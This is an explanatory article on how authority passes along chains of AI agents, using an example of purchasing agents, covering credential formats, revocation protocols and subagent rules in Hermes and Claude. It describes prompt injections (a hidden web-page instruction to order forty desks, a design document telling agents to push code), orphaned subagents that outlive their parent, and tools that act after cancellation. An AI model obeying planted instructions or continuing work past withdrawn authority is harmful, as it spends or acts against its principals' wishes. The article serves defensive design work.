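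Neither view determines how the firms should share the cost of forty unwanted desks. Norman and Reed's axiom doesn't either, because it can make every agent in the chain responsible without assigning any of them a share. Kolt calls this the problem of "many hands". He also warns against making liability depend on how closely a firm controlled its agent, since firms could then reduce their liability by supervising their agents less.

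Kolt suggests considering which firm was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to put it right. The marketplace could have tested S and limited the size of its orders, while Mara's company could have done little more than set a limit for P or avoid Q's service. This suggests holding the marketplace responsible, but Mara's company would be better able to pay for the loss if it were a large corporation and the marketplace were a small start-up.

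## How credentials carry limits from one agent to the next

Before S can order anything, an ordering service has to accept its request, and that service may have no information about P or Q. S therefore presents a credential, a digital record that proves its authority. Suppose Mara lets P place orders of up to €5,000, P lets Q place orders of up to €2,000, and Q lets S place orders of up to €500. These limits apply to each order, not to total spending.

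Ideally, S's credential would let the service check all three steps. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a human. Without one, an agent tends to reuse its user's credential or hold a permanent key with broad access. Either way, the service can't tell what Q allowed S to do.

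### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for a user to let one program use another service without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An authorisation server asks the user for consent and issues the calendar a token, a short signed record. The statements in a token, such as who the user is and when the token expires, are called claims.

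Basic OAuth covers one step, from a user to a program. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a standard for further steps. Mara's grant would travel like this:

1. Mara approves P at the authorisation server. The server signs a token for P that names Mara as the subject and allows orders of up to €5,000.
2. P sends this token back to the server and asks for one for Q. The server signs a new token with the €2,000 limit. Mara is still the subject, and a claim called `act` names Q as the current actor.
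3. Q asks for a token for S in the same way, with the €500 limit.

The `act` claim can also contain the earlier actors, one inside the other. In S's token it would read:

act: S (act: Q (act: P))

Only the server signs these tokens. The ordering service checks the server's signature, the expiry date, the current actor and whether the token's scope covers the order. The names of Q and P are included only for information, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

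A second claim, `may_act`, names a party that may become the next actor. If P's token names Q there, the server can refuse to exchange it for a token for R. The term pow(P, perm(Q, order)) in the calculus of authority certificates similarly fixes the next delegate in advance. But `may_act` only identifies the delegate, so the delegate's limits have to come from elsewhere in the token.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that `act` records who the actors were but not the limits that applied at each step, so S's token shows the €500 limit but not Q's €2,000 limit. They also point out that the server writes the whole claim without any proof from the agents. If somebody broke into the server and made it list Q as S's delegator, Q could not show that this was false. Q could also deny having appointed S when it really had.

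### A signed record for each step

Liu and colleagues propose adding a claim called `delegation_chain`, which contains a record of each handover between agents. S's token would have two:

- Q to S, with the time and the €500 limit
- P to Q, with the time and the €2,000 limit

The server signs each record, and the delegating agent can sign it too. Mara's grant to P has no record of its own, but the other records can refer to the evidence that she consented.

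When Q requests S's token, the server checks that Q's own token is valid and permits delegation, that €500 is within Q's limit, and that S is a genuine, active agent. The server can also pause to ask Mara for approval, which the draft recommends if she has never authorised S before, if the operation is risky, or if the chain crosses into another organisation. Mara would see S's identity and the task Q would give it, and she could refuse.

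This gives Mara back some of the choice that the maxim against sub-delegation protects, but only if she reads the requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them without reading them.

The ordering service then checks the following:

- The server's signatures on the token and on each record are valid, as are any signatures by P and Q.
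- The records join up, so that the agent that received authority in one record is the agent that delegates in the next, and the last recipient is S.
- The times are in order and the limits never widen.

S cannot hide Q's involvement by deleting a record, because the server's signature covers the whole token.

The parts of the draft that fill the two gaps are optional. The draft recommends but does not require the agent's signature, and a record can leave out the limit. A minimal record contains only the two agents, the time, a short description and the server's signature. With such a record, the service sees S's final limit but has to trust the server that Q's limit was at least as high. For detailed rules in some policy languages, no general method can decide whether one rule is narrower than another, so the draft lets the service rely on the server's signature instead.

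The draft also covers only single chains and leaves chains that converge to future extensions. S, which has authority from both Q and Leo, would presumably need two tokens and have to choose which to present.

None of this is a standard yet. Liu and colleagues published the first version in June 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires within six months, in this case on 8 December 2026. A competing proposal by Prasad and colleagues defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they show a service. Another, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, would add independently signed evidence from earlier steps, so that a service need not rely on the latest server to have copied the chain accurately.

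### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

In token exchange, an agent has to contact a server each time it delegates. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that each holder can narrow without contacting a server.

Macaroons use a keyed hash, written HMAC(key, message), which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key and the message can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The ordering service has a secret key K. It creates an identifier for the macaroon and computes the first code:

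c₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The service gives Mara the identifier and c₀. Whoever passes the macaroon on adds a restriction, called a caveat, and uses the latest code as the key for the next one:

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "order ≤ €5,000"), computed by Mara for P

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "order ≤ €2,000"), computed by P for Q

c₃ = HMAC(c₂, "order ≤ €500"), computed by Q for S

Each recipient gets the identifier, all the caveats so far and only the latest code. When S places an order, the service uses K to recompute the codes in sequence and compares the last one with c₃. If they match, it checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

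Suppose S wants to buy a €1,200 desk, so it deletes the €500 caveat. The service will compute c₂ from the shortened list, so S has to present c₂. S has only c₃ and can't get c₂ from it, because that would mean recovering a key from a code. Changing the caveat to "order ≤ €1,500" fails too, because S needs c₂ to compute the matching code. S can add "order ≤ €50,000", because that requires only c₃, but the €500 caveat still applies. Macaroons therefore enforce attenuation without a server.

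Macaroons are less good at recording the chain of delegation. S's macaroon contains three limits but no evidence of who added them. It also works for anyone who holds it, unless a caveat ties it to something like a particular network address. If Q gives S a copy of Q's own macaroon, S can spend up to €2,000 per order, and the service won't detect it.

Mara can reduce this risk with a third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. For example, she could require proof from the company's directory that the agent placing the order is one of the company's purchasing agents. The caveat resembles the membership conditions in Bandmann and colleagues' patterns, but it tests only the agent that uses the macaroon, not those that passed it on.

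Birgisson and colleagues also acknowledge that only the service with the secret key can check a macaroon. If ten suppliers had to accept Mara's macaroon, all ten would need K, and any of them could then forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant. Biscuit, a later token format, combines public-key signatures with a list of blocks that holders can only add to. UCAN also uses these signatures, but it puts each token inside the next, which according to *AIP* makes the size grow with the square of the chain's length.

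### Signatures from Mara, P and Q

South and colleagues adapt OAuth to AI agents by having the user sign the grant. P would carry three tokens:

- An ID token, signed by a provider that has confirmed Mara's identity.
- An agent-ID token, which describes P.
- A delegation token, signed by Mara, which refers to the other two and sets out what P may do and for how long.

The service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid token for Mara and a valid token for P. The agent-ID token can also describe what an agent is unable to do. In one example, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning. Ordinary credentials cover only permission, so they did not show that the agent was unable to watch a video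 it was allowed to access. If the portal had received a token describing this limit, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

South and colleagues suggest that the user state the limits in plain language, a language model turn them into formal rules, and the user review the result. They extend this method to requests between agents. For example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request and describes the limits in words. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table of transactions, and either the user or the first agent approves it.

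If P approved Q's version, two programs would have decided what Mara's words meant without asking her. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss errors in the rules and that a malicious instruction could make the model write rules that are too broad. They leave testing the translation to future work.

*AIP* builds on Biscuit and has every delegator sign. Mara's system signs the first block, which sets the limits for the whole chain. P uses its own key to sign a new block that names Q, lowers the limit to €2,000 and gives a reason for the delegation. Q does the same for S. If S is a temporary subagent, Q creates a key pair for it, and the public key serves as S's identity, so nobody has to register S. The ordering service looks up the public key of Mara's system, checks every signature and rejects any block that widens an earlier limit. S can add a final block that reports the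 result and the cost, but this is only S's own account unless Q or an outside auditor checks it and signs as well.

The designs differ mainly in who can narrow the credential, who can check it, and what evidence there is that Q appointed S:

| Credential | Who applies S's €500 limit | Who can check it | Evidence that Q appointed S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with `act` | The authorisation server | Any service that trusts the server | The server's statement |
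| Delegation-chain draft | The authorisation server | Any service that trusts the server | The server's signature, and Q's if included |
| Macaroon | Q | Only services with the secret key | None |
| AIP | Q | Any service that can find the public keys | Q's signature |

AIP's tests, all run on one laptop, suggest that speed and size are not obstacles. Checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond, and the token was under 2.5 kilobytes. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, compared with the 500 to 1,000 bytes that Liu and colleagues expect for each of their records. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds, and the model took almost all the rest.

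The security tests are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two were a delegation beyond the maximum number of steps and a delegation with no reason given. Ordinary tokens could not reject these because they have no such maximum and no field for a reason. The results therefore show that the software enforces its own rules. One of those rules is weak, since it accepts any text as a reason.

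Better credentials also don't help if a service doesn't check them. *AIP* cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. None of the servers required authentication.

### Letting a model choose the scope

Mara may not know which permissions a task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that choose them for her. One system, by El Helou and colleagues, issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task. If Q asked S to compare desk prices, such a system should let S read suppliers' catalogues but not order anything. Another system, CAPMAS, combines such matching with macaroons.

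The combination is sensible, but if the model wrongly includes permission to order, the macaroon prevents later agents from widening the scope further but doesn't remove the extra permission.

Permissions that exactly match an agent's plan can still give it too much authority if the plan requires more access than the task does. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report. It could process approved records on its own computer, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the assistant requests, even though the first would produce an equally good report and disclose less. They suggest that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing authority and request more only if it finds none.

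### Keeping the chain in a graph

*Overlaying Governance* instead proposes storing delegations in a central graph. The company's server records that Mara has delegated to P, P to Q and Q to S. It also records each agent's active session and that session's area of work, such as a project or department. Other programs check with the server before they let an agent act. Tokens can still carry new delegations to the server, but the server bases each decision on the current graph, which includes any changes made since a token was issued.

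The paper's main theorem concerns any permission that administrators extend from people to agents. If agent a has such a permission over a resource, there is a person u for whom all three of these conditions hold:

1. u has that permission under the organisation's existing rules.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from u to a.
3. a has an active session in an area that covers the resource.

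The proof relies on treating people and agents as separate types. The existing rules apply only to people, so an agent can get a permission only through the new rule, which requires both a delegation chain and a suitable session. Because the types are separate, adding agents also does not change what any person may do.

For example, a design document used by a team of coding agents may contain a hidden instruction to push the project's code to production. The agent that reads the document may try to follow the instruction, but the server refuses the attempt because that agent has no access to the code repository.

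The theorem compares an agent with a person, not with the agent that appointed it. If somebody opened S's session in a wider area than Q's, S could read files that Q could not, and all three conditions would still hold. To rule this out, the server would need a record of which areas and limits are narrower than others, and *Overlaying Governance* leaves that ordering to each organisation.

The performance tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, 30% longer than without agents. The mean more than doubled, because some checks were much slower. The comparison slightly disadvantages the new system because a fifth of its operations were updates to the graph, while the original system had none. The chains had at most three delegations, as many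 as in the chain from Mara to S, so the tests did not measure how the system performs with longer ones.

### A valid credential for the wrong order

The first limit may be too wide even if every signature is genuine and every later limit is narrower than the one before. In the sample token in Liu and colleagues' draft, a user has clicked a button to let a shopping assistant "manage cart". The assistant then delegates both cart and inventory operations to a second agent, and a note in the token classes this as a "medium" expansion of what the user said. The second agent passes on only permission to check the stock of one item. The agents narrowed the scope as they should, but the system had already widened it when it turned the user's words into a rule, and the service had no earlier credential to compare with that rule.

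Two systems can also treat the same grant differently. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the credential contains only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept it as valid and deliver the summary to Bob as well. Similarly, a marketplace that recognises only a general permission to "place orders" could perform its checks correctly and still accept an order above S's €500 limit.

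Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow, in practice, only what the approved policy permits. Testing this requires an accurate description of what each operation does, but an operation's behavior can change without a change to its name or inputs. For example, if a tool starts forwarding its data to an outside company, the old credential permits a disclosure that nobody approved.

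Finally, an order can be within S's scope but unrelated to the task. Suppose S reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to buy forty desks, one at a time, for €400 each. Each order is below S's limit, and the credential correctly traces back to Mara. *AIP* explicitly states that its tokens cannot prevent such misuse within scope.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends consulting two graphs before each action. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where the information behind the action came from. For the desk order, the authority graph leads back to Mara, and the information graph leads back to the supplier's page, which had no authority to order anything. A service that receives only S's credential can check only the authority graph.

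## Withdrawing authority from agents already at work

S has placed twelve of the forty desk orders when Mara notices them and withdraws her grant to P. A revocation scheme determines which agents lose authority as a result, but it does not stop what they have already started:

- S has sent a thirteenth order, which is waiting in the supplier's queue.
- S has scheduled a job that orders another desk every Monday.
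- Q has exchanged its token for a second one, which a delivery company accepts.
- Q has started a subagent on another firm's servers to book the deliveries.

Shutting down Q does not shut down its subagent, which is a separate program on a different machine. The orphaned subagent still has its instructions and its credential, but the agent that would have read its reports or told it to stop is gone.

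Mara has some obvious remedies, and Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain what each one leaves open:

| What Mara does | What she then knows | What can still lead to an order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels Q's task | A server received her request | Queued messages, subagents, orders in preparation |
| Revokes Q's token | The issuing server no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, services that rely on an earlier check, orders already accepted |
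| Ends Q's process | One program has stopped | Remote subagents, scheduled jobs, queues |

Even after Mara does all three, the supplier's software can still process the thirteenth order if the supplier's queue accepted it before she did any of them.

### What a cancellation request promises

The Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension covers tool calls that take too long for the caller to wait for. The server replies with a task number, and the caller checks back until the result is ready. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tasks first appeared in the protocol's November 2025 version and became an extension in July 2026.

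A caller can ask the server to cancel a task. Under the extension, the server only has to acknowledge the request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may then keep running and even finish normally. The caller may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request and need not check again. If P does this, it has followed the protocol but may never learn that the server went on to order the desks.

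The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors, gives the caller a little more, because the server returns the task's updated state, or an error if the task has already finished. The server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The standard also lets agents work together without seeing each other's internal state. This suits firms that want to keep their systems private, but it means P cannot check for itself what Q's server is still doing.

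Neither protocol could reasonably guarantee much more. Once a server has sent an order to the supplier, stopping the server's work does not recall the order. A cancellation request also identifies only one task. If that task has started others elsewhere, they stop only if the server passes the request on.

Cancellation can fail even within one company's software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that each had at least one way for a tool to complete its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

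### Which agents should lose authority

Before a system can stop anything, it has to know which agents have lost their authority. This is harder when several companies run the agents, because no single server may hold all the grants. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this case, along with signed evidence that any service can check. Their rule is:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

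G is the graph of all grants, and e is the withdrawn grant. The set reach(G) contains every agent that a chain of valid grants connects to a source. The backslash means "except for", so T(e) contains the agents that lose all their authority through the withdrawal.

Withdrawing e breaks every chain that uses it, so an agent is in T(e) exactly when every chain from a source to that agent uses e. An agent with even one chain that avoids e stays connected.

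When Mara withdraws her grant to P, the rule removes authority from P, Q and R, but S keeps its authority because it still has Leo's grant. This matches a weak global delete in Hagström and colleagues' classification. Under this rule, an agent needs only one valid chain of grants to keep its authority. If the company required both managers to approve S's orders, S would lose its authority too, and the system would need a different rule.

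Applying the rule to one withdrawal at a time can go wrong. Suppose P withdraws its grant to Q at the same moment as Leo withdraws his grant to S:

- Without P's grant alone, Q loses its authority, but S still has Leo's.
- Without Leo's grant alone, nobody loses authority, because S still has Q's.
- Without either grant, both Q and S lose their authority.

A system that calculates the first two results separately and combines them will revoke Q but leave S working without a valid chain. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and on average it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A system therefore must remove all the withdrawn grants before calculating which agents are still connected.

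### Replaying 1,960 withdrawals

VERA compares its rule with two simpler ones. One, tree-style revocation, removes the recipient of the withdrawn grant and everyone below it. If P withdrew its grant to Q, this rule would stop S despite Leo's grant. Tree-style revocation is correct when every agent has only one delegator, as one proposed "passport" system for agents requires.

The other rule removes only agents in the revoker's own domain, meaning the systems one organisation administers. Suppose Mara's company runs P and Q, a marketplace runs S, and Leo has granted nothing. If P withdrew its grant to Q, a revocation confined to the company would stop Q but not S. Many existing tools work this way. An OAuth token, for example, is revoked at the server that issued it.

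For the comparison, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each one 20 times. They recorded who had delegated to whom and then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant:

| Rule | Withdrawals with the correct result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-style | 35.7% | Removed the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where it had another delegator |
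| Confined to one domain | 49.0% | Missed somebody in all 880 cases where the correct set crossed a domain boundary |
| VERA | 100% | None |

VERA's score is perfect by definition, because its formula was the standard for a correct result. The repeats were deterministic, so the 1,960 withdrawals probably include only 98 different ones. Since the researchers chose the workflows, the percentages do not show how often these errors occur in practice.

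Some evidence suggests that agents often have more than one delegator. VERA reports 47 workflow graphs in 28 open-source LangGraph applications, and 31 of those graphs had a component with more than one parent. But an arrow in a workflow shows only that one component runs after another, and the first may not have granted the second any authority.

### Evidence that a service can check

A supplier cannot query every company's server about every order, so VERA gives it a bundle of evidence when a revocation arrives. For each agent that keeps its authority, the bundle contains one chain of signed, unrevoked grants. For each agent that loses its authority, the bundle contains a list, signed by the agent's operator, of all the grants the agent has accepted. The supplier checks that any unrevoked grant on such a list comes from another agent that is losing its authority.

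The signed lists prevent anyone from getting an agent shut out by omitting a grant from the bundle. If a rival of the marketplace left out Leo's grant, S would appear to depend on Q alone. But the marketplace has signed a list that includes Leo's grant, so the supplier would notice the omission. A signed roster of all the agents similarly prevents anyone from leaving out an agent. In the LangGraph tests, the software rejected all 260 bundles with a missing grant.

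In a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating the set took about 2 milliseconds and checking the evidence took about 460 milliseconds. That is acceptable because a supplier checks the evidence once per revocation, not once per order.

VERA does not deliver the revocation, so a supplier that has not received it will go on accepting orders from Q. The rule also covers agents but not the work they have already sent out, so it does not determine what happens to the thirteenth order. S keeps its authority, but it sent that order under Mara's grant, which she has since withdrawn.

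### Retiring Mara's authority step by step

Zhu and Wang address the work itself. They call a source of authority a "root" and aim for "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which one root's withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new to happen, while work under other roots continues.

Their protocol records two facts about each piece of work: which sets of sources would be enough to authorise it, and which set the agent actually used. For the thirteenth order, either {Mara} or {Leo} would be enough, and S used {Mara}. Each source's authority also has a version number. If Mara's is at version 7, the protocol works like this:

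1. The company's central ledger marks version 7 as retired. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages that agents have already sent under version 7.
2. The system finds all the work that used version 7, including the thirteenth order and the Monday job. It leaves alone any orders that S placed under Leo's grant.
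3. Each service that can carry out an order puts up a barrier, which rejects everything under version 7.
4. The services account for every message that was in transit.
5. Work that should continue moves to another source, in this case Leo.
6. Each service signs a report, and a checker decides from all the reports whether the retirement is complete.

Step 1 does not stop the queued order, because the supplier's system is separate from the company's ledger and may receive notice of the retirement later. If the supplier accepts the order before putting up its barrier, the order remains valid and the supplier signs a receipt for it. The supplier's log determines which came first, so the two companies' clocks do not have to agree.

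Step 4 is necessary because an order can still be travelling between services when the marketplace correctly reports that it has nothing left to send and the supplier correctly reports that it has nothing waiting. The protocol therefore gives each message its own number. For every message sent under version 7, the receiving service must record whether it accepted the message, its barrier rejected it, or the message expired. The numbers sent and the numbers recorded must match one by one, because the totals could be equal even if one message were missing and another were duplicated.

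### Moving the queued order to Leo

The thirteenth order can go ahead under Leo's grant only if the system makes a new authorisation decision. It checks that Leo's grant is current and sufficient on its own. It then replaces {Mara} with {Leo} in the order's record in one indivisible step, without changing what the order is for, and issues a single-use receipt.

This paperwork is necessary even though S has Leo's permission. If Leo's grant were enough by itself, every order S had placed for Mara would survive her withdrawal, and the records would still list her as its source. Zhu and Wang call this laundering authority through a shared agent. Stopping S completely would be the opposite mistake, because it would also end the work S was doing for Leo.

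If company policy had required both managers to approve the order, the only sufficient set would have been {Mara, Leo}. Retiring Mara's authority would then have left no other sufficient set to move the order to, so the order could not have continued.

The check shows that Leo's grant would allow the order, but not that Leo wants a desk. S placed this order because of a hidden instruction on a web page, and moving it to Leo would make him pay for Mara's problem. Moving the work makes sense when a manager has only changed jobs, but after an attack the company should probably let the barrier reject everything S queued during the suspicious period and let Leo reorder anything he needs.

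### What a certificate of retirement covers

If the checker finds everything in order, it issues a certificate. Zhu and Wang prove that no listed service will then accept anything new under version 7, and that every relevant order accepted before a barrier was in place has a receipt. The proof assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete and that every order passes through a service that enforces its barrier. These two assumptions are especially demanding. The certificate doesn't cover a phone call from S to a supplier who is not on the list.

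The certificate also does not undo anything. The company still has twelve desks and has to arrange any returns separately.

The tests were small. They consisted of 17 cases that ran locally, with no outside services, and the "orders" were harmless records. The most useful cases compared different ways of stopping the same worker program. The worker had already scheduled an act when the cancellation arrived. It acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to perform the act anyway:

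| Measures taken | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The service accepted the act |
| Authority retired, no barrier | 1 | The service accepted the act |
| Authority retired, barrier in place | 2 | The service rejected the act |

Two further cases, one with a restart and one with a program that held outdated records, also ended in rejection. This is good evidence that the barrier is what stops a late act. All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records the researchers had falsified. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the tests show that the software follows its design, not whether real suppliers and marketplaces could install such barriers or how long a retirement would take across several companies.

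### When a service reveals nothing

The checker can judge the retirement complete, incomplete or indeterminate. It returns "incomplete" when it finds a problem, such as a message with no recorded outcome, and "indeterminate" when a report is missing or contradicts another.

Suppose the marketplace offers no list of queued work, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipts. The company then sees the same evidence whether or not the marketplace has a delayed order from S. A checker that declares the retirement complete will be wrong if the order exists, and one that never does so will be wrong if there is no order. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound verdict is "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

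This could be common. A cancellation reply in MCP or A2A is not enough to prevent it, because the reply contains neither a barrier nor an account of what the task started elsewhere. The company also can't force the marketplace to provide more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, points out that when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone. Mara's company would need to agree with the marketplace on barriers and receipts before letting its agents place orders there.

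### Letting credentials run out

Short-lived credentials avoid much of this coordination. If S's credential lasts five minutes, S has to keep renewing it. The company can withdraw S's authority by refusing the next renewal, without having to find S or send a message to every supplier.

The drawback is the time before the credential expires. Liu and colleagues suggest a simple estimate of how many acts can slip through:

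acts = v × (T + d)

Here v is the rate at which the agent acts, T is how long its authority remains usable without a new check, and d is how long notice of the withdrawal takes to reach the issuing server. If S places two orders a minute, its credential lasts five minutes and the notice takes one minute to reach the server, S can place up to 12 more orders, worth up to €6,000 at its limit of €500 each.

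A one-minute credential would reduce this to four orders, or €2,000, but with 1,000 agents, the server would have to handle 1,000 renewals a minute instead of 200. If the server failed for more than a minute, every agent would lose its authority. A company might accept that risk for agents that make payments but not for agents that only compare prices.

Expiry is particularly useful against orphaned subagents, because it works even if nobody knows they exist. A design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials ties a subagent's credential to regular proofs that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes how this limits the "zombie window", the time a subagent can keep using its authority after its parent has stopped. If Q shut down, its delivery-booking subagent would soon lose its access too. But the proofs show only that Q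 is running, so if Q were following forged emails, they would presumably continue until somebody shut Q down.

An agent that works for a week on five-minute credentials needs a lasting right to renew them, and the company must be able to cancel that right. Any credential S holds when it schedules the Monday job will also expire before the job runs. S could store a long-lasting credential with the job, but that would defeat the purpose of short-lived ones. It is safer for the job to request a new credential each time it runs, because the company can then refuse.

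Expiry does not stop the thirteenth order if the supplier checks S's credential only when the order enters the queue, because the order could wait there for a week and still go through. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only when the service has a reliable clock and the time limit also covers any credentials derived from the original. For the queued order, the supplier would also have to check the credential again immediately before committing to the sale. An order still in the queue after five minutes would then fail, even if the supplier had never heard of Mara's withdrawal.

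## What AI systems are told about authority when they use subagents

An expiring credential limits S no matter how S interprets its instructions, but those instructions affect what S tries to do with the credential. A subagent usually gets its instructions from another AI agent. When P starts Q, P decides what to tell Q about the job and about Mara's limits. The software that runs P determines which tools Q receives and whether Q can start its own subagents. The company that trained the model also taught it general rules about whose instructions to follow.

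### What the parent tells the child

In Hermes, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool with a goal and some context. According to the company's *Subagent Delegation*, the software uses the goal and context to build the subagent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. The subagent receives none of the parent agent's earlier conversation.

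Suppose Mara has told P never to buy from a certain supplier. If P gives Q the goal "order forty desks as cheaply as possible" and leaves out the ban, Q can break it without disobeying its instructions. The only things Hermes copies into the child's instructions without the parent's help are the files that describe a project's conventions, so Mara's ban would be safer in one of those files than in her conversation with P.

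A Hermes parent gives its child a system prompt, which a developer would normally write, so it addresses the child from a developer's position. It can also send corrections while the child works, which the child receives as user messages. The parent can steer or stop only its own descendants. Requests from outside the agent must come from the session that started the child because, according to the documentation, "knowing a global subagent id is not authority". This is a counts-as rule in software, since the same request from another session has no effect.

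When the child finishes, only its final summary enters the parent's conversation. The summary can be wrong, so Hermes adds some facts. For example, if a child reports that a program it started is still watching for a delivery, but Hermes stopped that program when the child finished, Hermes sends the parent a notice of this with the summary.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also hands work to subagents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes them as other "Claudes" working in parallel, and acknowledges that users may find the work harder to understand and steer because it no longer forms a single visible thread. Hermes users can open a live tree of subagents, read what each one is doing and stop one without stopping the others.

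### Inherited tools

A Hermes subagent inherits the tools that its parent has enabled, and the parent's model cannot choose them. The parent therefore cannot give a subagent a tool that the parent lacks, which satisfies attenuation, but it also cannot give the subagent fewer tools. If P can place orders and read contracts, and wants Q only to compare prices, Q still receives the tools for both.

Hermes gives no subagent the tools to ask the user questions, write to shared memory, send messages to other platforms or schedule further work in the parent's name, even if the parent has them. The last restriction is aimed at cases like S's Monday job. But subagents can still run code, so a subagent might write a program that does the same thing as a missing tool, unless the operating system or network prevents it.

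If P tells Q that Mara has approved an unusual order, the ban on questions to the user prevents Q from confirming this with her. Q can only ask P, which made the claim.

Users can also let a child have access that its parent lacks. They define several profiles, each with its own model and credentials, and list the ones that a parent may use for its children. The parent chooses a profile by name, and the child works with that profile's credentials. Nous Research warns users to list only profiles whose keys they are happy for the parent's agent to use. This is good advice because the parent writes the child's instructions, so a parent whose child has the payroll keys can do much of what it could do if it held them itself. The arrangement still stays within the authority the user granted, because the user authorised it.

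Documentation can also be wrong about what a subagent inherits. Anthropic's documentation had stated that the subagents started by Claude's dynamic workflows feature always run in a mode that allows limited file editing without the user's approval, whatever mode the user had chosen for the session. *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that these subagents instead inherited the session's approval mode. Users who let the main agent run commands without asking were therefore unknowingly letting its subagents do so too.

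The subagents would pass a check for attenuation because they had no more freedom than the session that started them, but they had more than the user had reason to expect. A user might have accepted a permissive session because, according to the documentation, its subagents would be restricted.

### Starting more subagents

By default, a Hermes subagent cannot start other subagents. A parent can label a child an "orchestrator" so that it can start its own, but only the user can make the label take effect, by raising the maximum depth from one to at least two. Another setting turns off further delegation.

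Hermes does not limit the depth a user can choose. Nous Research warns that with a depth of three and three children per agent, the lowest level can contain 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 agents working at once. With the default of ten simultaneous children per agent, that level could contain 1,000.

Each child can take up to 250 turns, or rounds of tool calls. Like the spending limits on Q and R, this limit applies to each agent separately, so ten children can take 2,500 turns between them. Hermes limits the total number of subagents only in sessions that answer one request and then close, with a default maximum of two. Nous Research added this limit after finding that most subagents in such sessions were rechecking the parent's work, and each had to reread the same files at the user's expense.

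### Anthropic's rules for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a description of the character and conduct that the company wants its models to have. It calls the parties whose instructions Claude should act on "principals". They are Anthropic, operators (mainly businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Operator and user are roles, so an AI agent can fill either.

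When Claude directs other agents, it relates to them as an operator or user relates to Claude. It is supposed to treat what they send back as information, not as instructions. If P directs Q and both run on Claude, Q should normally follow P's reasonable instructions. But if Q's report ends with "now change the supplier's bank details", P should treat that sentence as information and decide for itself whether Mara would want the change.

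This arrangement fits how Hermes delivers instructions, since the parent there fills both the developer and user roles. It also means that subagents start out trusting their parent even if it has been hijacked. The constitution tries to limit the damage by asking Claude to treat other agents as colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith but also some caution. Claude should refuse to join them in harmful or deceptive conduct, even when they are copies of Claude.

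### An approval passed along

Suppose Q, which cannot change suppliers' bank details, tells the finance agent F that Mara has approved new details for the desk supplier. Attenuation does not determine whether F should believe this.

Under Claude's constitution, if an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval, rather than as the approval itself. The constitution also states that authority to approve cannot expand as it passes down a chain of command.

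In the notation of the calculus of authority certificates, the question is whether Q has this power:

pow(Q, perm(F, change bank details))

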